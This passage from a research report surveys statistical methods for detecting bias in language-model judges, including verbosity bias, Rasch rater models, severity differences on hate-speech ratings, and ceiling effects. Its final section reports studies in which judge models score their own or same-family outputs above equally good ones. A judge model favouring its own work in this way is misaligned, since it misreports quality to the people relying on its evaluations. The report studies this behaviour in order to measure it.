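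The assumption is much safer when researchers make it true by design, as Xu and colleagues did to measure verbosity bias. They built pools of 30 short overviews of the Moon, each with six statements from a bank of true and false ones, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to about half of the overviews, selecting them so that the padding had almost no correlation with quality. The researchers asked each judge to compare the overviews in pairs and pick the more accurate and complete one. Every pool had five fully correct overviews, and "recall" is the share of those five that ended up in the top five.

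| Judge | Pools | Verbosity coefficient $\hat{c}$ | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
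| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | +0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A positive coefficient means the judge favoured elaborated answers. This bias was strong in five cheaper judges, and correcting for it raised their recall by 0.20 to 0.32. Only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for a gain to reach significance, and both of their gains did. Most of the stronger judges found all five correct answers without the correction, but each had only one to three pools, so this is weak evidence that they have no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect recall with a coefficient of +0.46, and a bias of that size could still change how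 it ranks answers that are closer in quality.

With real answers, length can be a sign of quality. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. LLMBar includes answer pairs designed to make the worse answer more attractive. For one group of these pairs, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 86%. However, Xu and colleagues fitted that correction to the human verdicts, which contain information that judge scores lack.

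In their simulations, the correction did harm when the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending mostly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers. A researcher can't tell whether a real task exceeds that threshold without measuring quality some other way.

### Trusted labels and paired renderings

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of bringing in outside information. In the first, the researcher collects trusted verdicts on a few pairs, from people or a strong judge, and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those verdicts at least as often as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but those trials reused 60 pools, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The check is also conservative. With 40 trusted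 verdicts, it allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases with a spurious verbosity effect. If the verdicts come from a strong judge, the check won't detect any bias that judge shares with the cheap one.

In *paired rendering*, the researcher writes each piece of content in a terse form and an elaborate form and assumes that both have the same quality. When the judge compares the two, $\theta$ cancels, and the log-odds of choosing the elaborate form are $c + \kappa$ if it comes first. Swapping the order gives $\kappa$, and $c$ follows. Moving $c$ by up to 1 changed the log-likelihood by 10.8 nats with eight pieces of content and by 172.7 nats with 40. When Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts without the pairing information, the change was again 0.0000.

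This design is harder to use for model families because, while a writer can lengthen an answer and keep its facts, the same answer can't come from two models. The nearest equivalent may be to have a model from family F rewrite R's answers, ask people to confirm that the substance is the same, and see whether the judge's verdicts change. That would measure how F's phrasing affects the verdicts, but not the effect of the content that F tends to include.

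### Anchors and purification

Exam analysts have the same problem when they estimate ability from the exam itself. Chen and colleagues explain that traditional DIF methods rely on an *anchor set*, which is a group of items already known to be free of DIF. The analyst uses the anchors to measure how much the groups really differ in ability, then tests the remaining items. If some of the anchors do have DIF, the tests give more false alarms and miss more real cases.

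Without trusted anchors, an analyst might match responses on total score, but this hides any bias that affects every criterion equally. Suppose a judge scores responses on ten criteria and gives family F an extra point on each. An F response that totals 60 deserves only 50. If the analyst compares F and R responses that all total 60, the two families have the same average score on each criterion, so no criterion shows differential item functioning (DIF).

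Analysts often try to improve the match by *purification*. They match on the total, drop the items with the most apparent DIF, recalculate the total from the rest, and repeat until the set stops changing. This works when few items are biased. Suppose the judge gives F an extra point on two of the ten criteria, and that responses are equally good on all of them. Matching on the total makes the judge look 0.8 points too lenient toward F on those two criteria and 0.2 points too harsh on the eight fair ones. After the analyst drops the two, matching on the other eight is fair and reveals the full extra point on each of the two.

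If the judge instead gives the extra point on eight criteria, the two fair ones look harsh by 0.8 and the analyst drops them. The remaining eight are all lenient by the same amount, so they show no DIF. Statisticians call it *masking* when biased items hide one another's bias and *swamping* when they make sound items look biased. Chen and colleagues warn that purification is vulnerable to both when several items have DIF. They add that its p-values are unreliable because the analyst uses the same data to choose the anchors and test for DIF.

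Their own method needs no anchors. It looks for the solution with the least total DIF and gives valid p-values, provided that enough items are DIF-free. If eight of ten criteria were lenient, it would reach the same wrong answer as purification. It is easier to believe that enough items are DIF-free in a translated exam, where a few questions may have been translated badly, than in a judge's scores. One model applies all the criteria, and if a family's phrasing affects its scores, it may well affect them on every criterion.

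### What can anchor harm or truth

For factual questions with short answers, an answer key is probably the best anchor for judges' scores. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) used answers already known to be correct or incorrect to check whether judges' ratings on a five-point scale reflected quality. Without the key, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32, a difference of 1.59 points. With the key, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a difference of 3.30. A better statistical model of the ratings made without the key could not have recovered the information the key provided.

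Harm has no answer key, so researchers mostly rely on labels from experts or trained raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that rating criteria can have more than one reasonable interpretation, but raters usually have to choose a single label. Some of the judge's apparent errors may therefore be differences of interpretation. If one model family writes ambiguous responses more often, those differences will look like bias related to that family.

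The labels also have to cover each family. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that compares two versions of a system using a judge whose error rates differ between them. It concludes that human labels from both versions can estimate or bound the bias. If only one version has labels, the judge's errors on the other remain unknown. A small number of labels may be enough, at least for general quality ratings, since *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a small set to bring six judges closer to human ratings.

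Researchers can also plant examples, for instance by inserting a false statement into a correct answer. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English answers in which a length setting cut one model's planted wrong answers down to a few words. These truncated answers produced a statistically robust 32-point effect across languages. Researchers should therefore read the planted examples before using them. They should also plant them in each family's own writing, because a judge that catches errors in one model's prose may miss them in another's.

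### Rater effects in human labels

Human raters make systematic errors too. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, focus on severity, where a rater gives low scores across the board, and centrality, where a rater keeps to the middle of the scale. They reanalysed an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly models but also human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement was poor to moderate (weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50).

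Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted the scores with a many-facet Rasch model:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives summary $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. The terms on the right are the summary's quality $\theta_n$, the criterion's difficulty $\delta_i$, the rater's severity $\rho_j$ (higher is harsher) and a threshold $\tau_{jk}$ that captures how that rater uses the scale.

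Before the adjustment, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, had the highest average score of any model. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had happened to get harsh raters, including one who strongly tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

The adjusted ranking may not be right either. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each source's summaries because they could not estimate a version that included the source as an extra term. Separate fits share a zero point only if the analyst assumes one, for example by assuming that the raters are on average equally severe towards every source. If the raters were harsher on one source, the model would treat their harshness as lower quality, just as it would treat a bias shared among judges as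 a difference in quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept.

The choice of raters can greatly affect safety labels. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, analysed 36,400 human safety ratings of AI conversations and found detection rates of 39.1% for Asian moderators and 28.7% for White moderators. If one group had labelled only family R's responses and the other only family F's, two equally harmful families could have ended up about ten percentage points apart. The usual protection is for every rater to label responses from every family without knowing which model wrote them, so that a harsh rater is harsh on every family. Blinding doesn't help with a rater who dislikes one family's style, because the style is still in the text.

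People and judges also need to use the same rubric before anyone compares their errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of judges that mark essays, looked for halo, the tendency to let a general impression affect the score on every criterion. Its planned comparison, which used different scoring instruments, suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained people. When the researchers repeated the comparison with matched instruments, they found no credible excess of halo in the judges.

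### Ceilings and floors

A judge that treats every family alike can still seem biased if its scores reach the end of the scale. Researchers often test for self-preference by taking the gap between a judge's scores for its own family and for other models, then subtracting the same gap in other judges' scores. *K-Bench* (2026) and *CompanionBench* (2026) both use versions of this double difference to remove differences in strictness and in the models' real quality. The subtraction can fail to remove these differences if a score has no room to rise.

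Suppose responses from family F deserve 4.5 out of 5 and all other responses deserve 3.5. A strict judge gives exactly those scores, a gap of 1. A lenient judge adds a point to each score, capped at 5, so it gives 5 and 4.5, a gap of 0.5. Neither judge applies a different standard to F, but if the strict judge belongs to F, the double difference is +0.5 and it appears to favour its own family, while if the lenient judge belongs to F, the double difference is −0.5 and it appears to penalise its own family.

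Judges can also differ in how they use the bottom of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far models encourage one-sided emotional attachment, repeated its pre-registered tests with a second judge. The two judges ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), but the second rarely gave a zero, so control conversations averaged 1.21 with it and 0.29 with the first. Each test measured how far a model's score rose above its control score, so switching judges mattered most for the models with the lowest control scores, Anthropic's Claude models. In one set of 24 tests, 22 were significant with the first judge and 12 with the second.

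With the second judge, both Claude models had negative effects on all three dimensions. A floor alone would normally shrink an effect towards zero without reversing it, so something else probably contributed too. *CoMPASS* suggests that the second judge applied one clause of the rubric to criteria that the clause was not written for.

One check is whether an effect also appears in scores away from the end of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how earlier scores in the prompt influence a judge. Downward shifts were larger near the top of a five-point scale, as a ceiling would produce. But scores further from the top also fell, by 0.23 points on average, so the ceiling could not explain the whole effect.

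Another check is a Tobit model, which treats a score at the maximum as "this high or higher" and estimates the effect on a scale with no upper limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, used one on a question where the treatment raised the share of top answers from 3.8% to 10.7%. The Tobit model increased the estimated effect only from 0.49 to 0.53 standard deviations. If half the scores were at the maximum, the estimate would depend much more on the distribution the model assumes for scores above it.

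Scores away from the limits can mislead too, because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating such scores as evenly spaced numbers can reverse estimated effects, and that more data doesn't fix this. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews alternatives to the double difference for outcomes with a limited range, including comparisons of odds. The choice of measure can determine whether two judges appear to differ. If one judge passes 60% of F's answers and 50% of everyone else's, and another passes 93% and 90%, the double difference is 7 percentage points, but the odds ratio is about 1.5 for both judges.

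## Rater models applied to language-model judges

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of a summary from the strictness of the people rating it. The same model works when the rater is a language model, and an extra term can test whether a judge applies the same standard to different groups of responses. Researchers have fitted such models to ratings of hate speech, essays and summaries, but apparently not yet to safety or truthfulness verdicts grouped by generator family.

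### The many-facet Rasch model

The basic Rasch model describes answers to a yes/no question, such as whether a comment is insulting. The log-odds of a "yes" are $\theta_n - \delta_i$, where $\theta_n$ is the level of comment $n$ on the construct being measured and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$. When the two are equal, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. An item about genocide is more difficult than one about insults because a comment has to be more extreme to get a "yes" on it.

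The many-facet model also subtracts the severity $\alpha_j$ of rater $j$. For items with several ordered answers, such as "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", it subtracts a threshold $\tau_k$ for the step up to category $k$. The log-odds that a rater picks category $k$ over the one below it are therefore the comment's level minus the other three terms.

Suppose $\theta_n$ is 1.5, $\delta_i$ is 0.5 and $\tau_k$ is 0.2. A rater with severity 0 takes the step up with log-odds of 0.8, or odds of about 2.2. For a rater with severity 1, the log-odds are −0.2 and the odds are about 0.8. The first rater's odds are 2.7 times the second's, and using the model means assuming that this ratio holds for every comment, item and step. If it does, the analyst can estimate each rater's severity once and adjust for it everywhere.

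Higher severity always lowers the score, but what a low score means depends on the scale. A severe essay marker gives low marks. On a harm scale, where higher categories are worse, a severe rater flags less readily, which most people would call lenient. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) measured hatefulness, so in its results a lower severity means that a rater flags more readily.

Two further terms, which Sachdeva and Boudol added in separate models, relax the assumption of a constant ratio:

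$$\ln\frac{P_{nijkm}}{P_{nij(k-1)m}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \mu_{ij} - \beta_{jm}$$

The rater-by-item term $\mu_{ij}$ adjusts a rater's severity for one item, and the rater-by-group term $\beta_{jm}$ adjusts it for responses from group $m$. Severity that changes with the group or condition is called *differential rater functioning*.

If the groups are generator families, $\beta_{jm}$ directly tests whether a judge uses the same scale for every family. Suppose a judge has a $\beta$ of 0 for family R and 0.7 for family F. Given two equally harmful responses, one from each family, the judge's odds of choosing the more harmful category are about twice as high for R's ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$). If $\beta$ is the same for every family, the judge's scores are invariant across families under this model. The severity $\alpha_j$ can't show this because it averages over all the families.

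As with the DIF tests, $\theta$ has to come from an outside anchor, such as human ratings that are fair to each family. Otherwise a bias that all the judges share would count as a real difference between families. The term also assumes that any difference in severity is the same at every level of $\theta$.

### Hate speech ratings on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used a corpus of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items. The items include sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, violence, genocide and an overall question on whether the comment is hate speech. The researchers fixed the comment levels and item difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models on 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

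All nine models flagged more readily than the median human. The last column follows from the severities:

| Model | Severity (lower = flags more readily) | Odds of a more hateful rating, relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.4 |
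| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.0 |

Models from the same developer can differ in severity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B are 0.58 logits apart. In a larger set of 33 models, those from one developer could also differ widely, and more capable models tended to flag less readily ($r = 0.52$).

Of the 90 rater-by-item terms, 30 were significant. Given their overall severity as raters, all nine models were more likely than expected to flag comments on the overall hate speech question, and they were generally less likely than expected to flag dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, one comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language. About 65% of people called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe items more literally, while applying the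 hate speech label to almost any negative language near a mention of an identity group. Asking only the overall question would therefore have made the models look much stricter than people, while asking only about genocide might have made them look more lenient.

The researchers also reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first. In this order, most models were less likely to flag the same comments, and the change was significant for the four models with the lowest capability scores. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of moving up a category were 1.84 times as high in the original order.

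The models rated 5,990 comments aimed at 14 identity groups, and 82 of the 126 rater-by-group terms were significant. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and the models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The less capable models flagged comments about Black people more readily than expected, while the more capable ones generally flagged them less readily.

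The group tests used 5,990 comments and the item tests only 70, so the group tests could detect much smaller effects. The higher rate for the group tests (82 of 126, against 30 of 90 for the item tests) therefore doesn't show that the target group matters more than the item. The count of 82 is probably also too high. Some of the tests have as many as 7,959 degrees of freedom, more than the number of comments, so they must treat a model's ten answers about one comment as independent. Those answers are unlikely to be independent, because each model gave all ten in one reply. The overall finding still holds. The joint chi-squared statistic is 2,723 on 135 degrees of freedom, and even divided by ten, as if ten answers held no more information than one, it is far above what chance would produce.

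The result on comments about Muslims could also come from an error in the human anchor, which all nine models share. If the human raters were too reluctant to flag these comments, every model would appear too ready to flag them. The split between models over comments about Black people is harder to explain this way, because an error in the anchor would shift every model in the same direction.

### Agreement and correlation

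Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a scale to the nine models' ratings alone, without the human anchor. It ranked the comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The models still had all the differences described above, even though many researchers would take a correlation this high as good evidence that models can replace human raters.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with the truth even when the judge has a large bias between groups. Suppose a judge makes no random errors but adds a constant to the score of every response from one of two equally large and equally harmful families. If the constant is half a standard deviation of true harmfulness, its scores still correlate at 0.97 with the truth. A constant of about 0.88 standard deviations would lower the correlation to 0.916.

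Agreement can also hide a rating scale that doesn't work. The thresholds should rise with each category, because a comment should need to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree". If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the category between them is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is. The models' thresholds had no overall order on dehumanisation, violence or genocide. Yet their agreement on violence was fairly high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), since raters who all skip the middle categories still agree. People had trouble with these items too, and the corpus's creators had already merged the five answers on genocide into two because the human thresholds were out of order.

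*LLM Judges as Raters*, the pre-registered audit of essay marking, found a similar problem with overall severity. Twelve judges each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. But Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Correlation doesn't reflect these differences in severity because adding a constant to all of a judge's marks leaves the correlation unchanged.

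Alpha falls when raters differ in severity, but it can still be very high if the material varies enough. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared toxicity ratings of 521 sentences from 120 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale. Overall agreement between the combinations was 0.96, yet their average ratings differed by up to 1.08 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The sentences covered many levels of toxicity, so ratings varied much more between sentences than between judges.

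### Severity across tasks and versions

The essay audit also tested whether severity affects which judge agrees best with people, and found no effect beyond chance, one of its two pre-registered null results. Subtracting each judge's severity reversed 16 pairs in the ranking, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance could produce one as large as 0.107. The test could have missed any real reversal smaller than about 0.11. Because it ranked judges rather than writers, it also doesn't show whether severity distorts a comparison of generators.

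The other null result concerned the audit's prediction that a new version of a judge would change in severity but agree with people as well as before. Severity shifted in all five version changes, by as much as 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but agreement also clearly moved in four of the five, so the prediction failed. This is mildly reassuring, because a researcher who monitored agreement might have noticed most of the updates. Severity shifted in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet line, so the severity of one version is a poor guide to the severity of the next.

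Severity didn't carry over reliably between sets of essays either. An exploratory analysis compared the Brazilian essays with 1,400 English ones and flagged 5 of 11 judges for differential functioning. Shifts in severity across the panel ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. The two sets differ in language, genre and rubric, so the cause is unclear. However, replacing the five criteria with a single overall mark on the same Brazilian essays changed severity by almost as much.

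In *LLM Judges as Raters*, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human marks, on two of the four English essay sets. Of the other two sets, one showed no such pattern and one showed the reverse. The paper sorted the essays by one human rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater's to avoid a statistical artefact. A safety judge that compressed its scores in this way would understate the difference between a more harmful model family and a less harmful one, even if it scored equally harmful responses from both the same.

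Toxicity ratings depended on the judge's design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define bias as the judge's average rating minus the human average, so a positive value means the judge overstates toxicity. Changing only the rating scale shifted the bias by up to 0.93 points. Most of this instability came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overstated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because zero suggests "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Among the other scales, the choice made an average difference of only 0.07 points. Changing the judge model shifted the bias by up to 0.53 points and was the main influence on whether it was positive or negative.

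### Which responses are hard to judge

A judge can have the right severity on average and still have difficulty with different responses than people do. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied this using 1,600 SummEval summaries from 16 summarisation systems. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to eight human raters and another to 17 open-weight judges with at most 14 billion parameters. For each summary and criterion, they calculated "residual hardness", the average absolute gap between the actual ratings and those the Rasch model predicted. It is large when raters diverge in ways that severity and the model's other terms don't explain.

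The two groups' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.371 for quality but only 0.089 for hardness. When Cong and colleagues compared the three expert raters with the seven largest judges, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, but the correlation for hardness was still only 0.092. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation for hardness, since three or eight people can give only a rough estimate of how hard one summary is.

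The judges and people differed in which criteria they found hard. Consistency, which is about whether the source article supports the summary's claims, is the criterion closest to truthfulness. If a rating task counts as hard when its difficulty is above the group's overall median, 74.7% of consistency tasks were hard for the judges and 50.8% were hard for people. Coherence tasks were hard more often for people (57.3%) than for the judges (34.8%). The number of digits and negations in a summary helped predict which consistency tasks were hard only for the judges, though not very accurately. If one generator puts more numbers in its summaries than another, its factual scores may be noisier.

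Cong and colleagues also compared generators that copy sentences from the article with generators that write new wording. The copied summaries were hard for the judges in 51.8% of cases and for people in 38.9%. The newly worded summaries were hard slightly more often for people than for the judges. Hardness has no sign, so we can't tell from these figures whether the judges scored either type too high.

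### Consistency across prompts

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a graded response model, which gives the probability that a response scores at least $k$:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k \mid \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ now denotes the quality of response $j$, $\beta_{pk}$ is the threshold for score $k$ under prompt $p$, and $\alpha_p$ is a slope that sets how sharply the scores separate good responses from bad ones. Unlike in a Rasch model, the slope can vary between items. The items are four versions of the same grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

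The method first runs two checks on a judge's consistency. The first is how much the spread of quality within each score varies between prompts, which is limited to 10%. The second is marginal reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, which must be at least 0.7. None of the seven judges passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of the four SummEval criteria, while Llama 4 Maverick passed on none. All seven had poor reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53, when rating whether a line of dialogue was understandable.

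A judge that favours one generator family under all four prompts could pass these checks, because the estimate of $\theta_j$ comes from the judge's own scores.

The second stage compares the judge with human raters, but it could miss the same bias because it measures the distance between their overall distributions of estimated quality and doesn't compare the estimates response by response. Swapping the estimates for F's responses with those for R's would leave that distance unchanged. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture self-preference and leave the use of DIF for that purpose to future work.

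### The missing test by generator family

Sachdeva and Boudol's group test has the right form for comparing model families, but its groups are the targets of hate speech in comments written by people. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses essays written by students. In the toxicity study, Grok 4.1 wrote every sentence, so there is no second generator to compare. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no differential item functioning (DIF) or rater-by-group test that grouped texts by generator family for a safety or truthfulness judge. These searches could have missed a study published elsewhere.

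*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) comes closest to answering this report's question. Three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families, answered the same questions. The analysis subtracted the human preference from each judge's preference among the three answers, then subtracted the average effect among judges from outside the family in question. The remaining effects ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, with no p-value below 0.58. This is evidence against judges especially favoring their own family in that dataset. The analysis can't detect a bias that all the judges share, because the last subtraction removes it.

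In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the results of seven judges fell by an average of 17.8 points when Claude rather than GPT-4o wrote the test material. The largest drop, on sensitivity to factual errors, was 40 points. GPT-4o had rated the two sets as equally subtle, but a language model's rating is weak evidence, and Claude's set may have been harder. The judges' ranking stayed mostly the same.

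Other studies use part of this design. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests whether safety judges are invariant across five rewrite conditions, but not across generators. *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) estimate how much a judge favours its own work, which amounts to a rater-by-group term with two groups, "own" and "other".

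A direct test would need little new theory. Researchers could keep Sachdeva and Boudol's equation, replace the target group with the generator family, and fix $\theta$ from blind human ratings of harm or truth. The main obstacle is probably the number of human ratings. For a yes/no judge that flags a share $p$ of responses, the number needed from each of two families to detect an odds ratio $OR$ with 80% power is roughly

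$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{p(1-p)(\ln OR)^2}$$

Detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 requires about 380 responses per family if the judge flags half of them, and about 1,060 if it flags a tenth. Both figures assume that the responses are independent and the human ratings are error-free, so a real study would need more. The human-labelled samples in *Refusing the Impossible* and *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* each had fewer than 380 responses across all generators.

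## Preference for a judge's own outputs and its own family

A developer that needs a judge may well pick one of its own models, as the Qwen team did when it used Qwen3Guard to reward Qwen3-4B. If a judge favors its own family's writing, that family's scores will be too high.

*Self-preference* means a judge scores its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. *Family preference* means it scores outputs from other models in its family higher than equally good outputs from models outside the family. The main difficulty in measuring either is establishing that two outputs are equally good, and most of the progress since 2023 has come from better ways of doing that.

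### Raw comparisons and gold judgments

In 2023 and 2024, researchers often compared a judge's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other outputs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used this comparison to study whether judges that recognise their own text also favour it. *Play Favorites* points out that the comparison is flawed because the gap in scores includes any real difference in quality. Other researchers, including Zheng and colleagues (2023), compared win rates from a model judge with those from human judges, but did not specify how the two should relate if the model judge were unbiased.

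Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtracted an outside estimate of quality. Their DBG score (the *d*ifference between the *b*iased judge and the *g*old judge) is

$$\text{DBG} = W_{judge} - W_{gold}$$

Here $W_{judge}$ is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's. $W_{gold}$ is the share in which a "gold" panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) picks the judge's answer. A positive score means the judge overrates its own answers.

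Subtracting the gold rate can change which judge looks biased. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each compared their own answers with the other's, Qwen picked its own 52.3% of the time and Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time, so Qwen appears to favour itself. But the gold panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Against that rate, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, with a DBG score of −2.2 points, and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points.

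This is only as reliable as the gold panel. Human annotators agreed with the panel on 74 of 100 comparisons, which is reasonable for open-ended questions. But both sets of answers in that check came from Llama models, so the check couldn't show whether the panel favours one family over another.

### A regression with human scores

In *Play Favorites*, the outside standard is human. The researchers collected answers to 596 prompts from nine GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral models, 5,364 completions in all. Three trained people rated each completion on up to six criteria, such as helpfulness and logical correctness, and the same nine models then served as judges. The researchers fitted this regression:

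$$\tilde{S}_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{same family},\, m \neq j] + \eta_d + \varepsilon_{idmj}$$

The left side is the score that judge $j$ gives to model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on criterion $d$, and $S_{idm}$ is the average human score for the same answer. The term $\delta_j$ measures how lenient the judge is with every model, $\beta_j$ measures how closely it follows the human scores, and $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between criteria. Self-preference is measured by $\gamma_j$ and family preference by $\lambda_{F(j)}$, with positive values meaning favouritism. If $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, a judge will give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's when people scored both at 0.5.

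The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings predicted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B was clearly harsher on its own outputs. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. These effects were small, with a typical self-preference effect of about 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02.

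Noise in the human scores could produce some of this. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most answers received high ratings, so average agreement was low once corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28). If 0.28 is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54. The regression would then adjust for only about half of a real difference in quality, and the rest would show up in the self and family terms. A model whose answers deserved an extra 0.04 could appear to favour itself by about 0.02.

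I doubt this is the whole explanation, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude 2, a much weaker model. The estimates also changed little when the researchers controlled for length or replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a held-out family.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Even when a gold standard establishes which answer is better, a judge may pick its own inferior answer because it can't tell the difference. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points, against 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, and concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But a judge that chooses at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers should win only 8% of the time, its DBG score will be 42 points with no favouritism at all.

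Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with this by changing the answer and keeping the judge. They started with questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior to a reference model's, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. They then replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the reference, and recorded the vote again. For a judge $J$, a reference $R$ and a substitute model $K$, the test averages

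$$\Delta s = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

where $s_J(a, b)$ is the probability that the judge votes for answer $a$ over answer $b$. A judge that votes for its own losing answers 45% of the time and for other models' losing answers 40% of the time has a self-preference of 5 points. The other 40 points are ordinary error.

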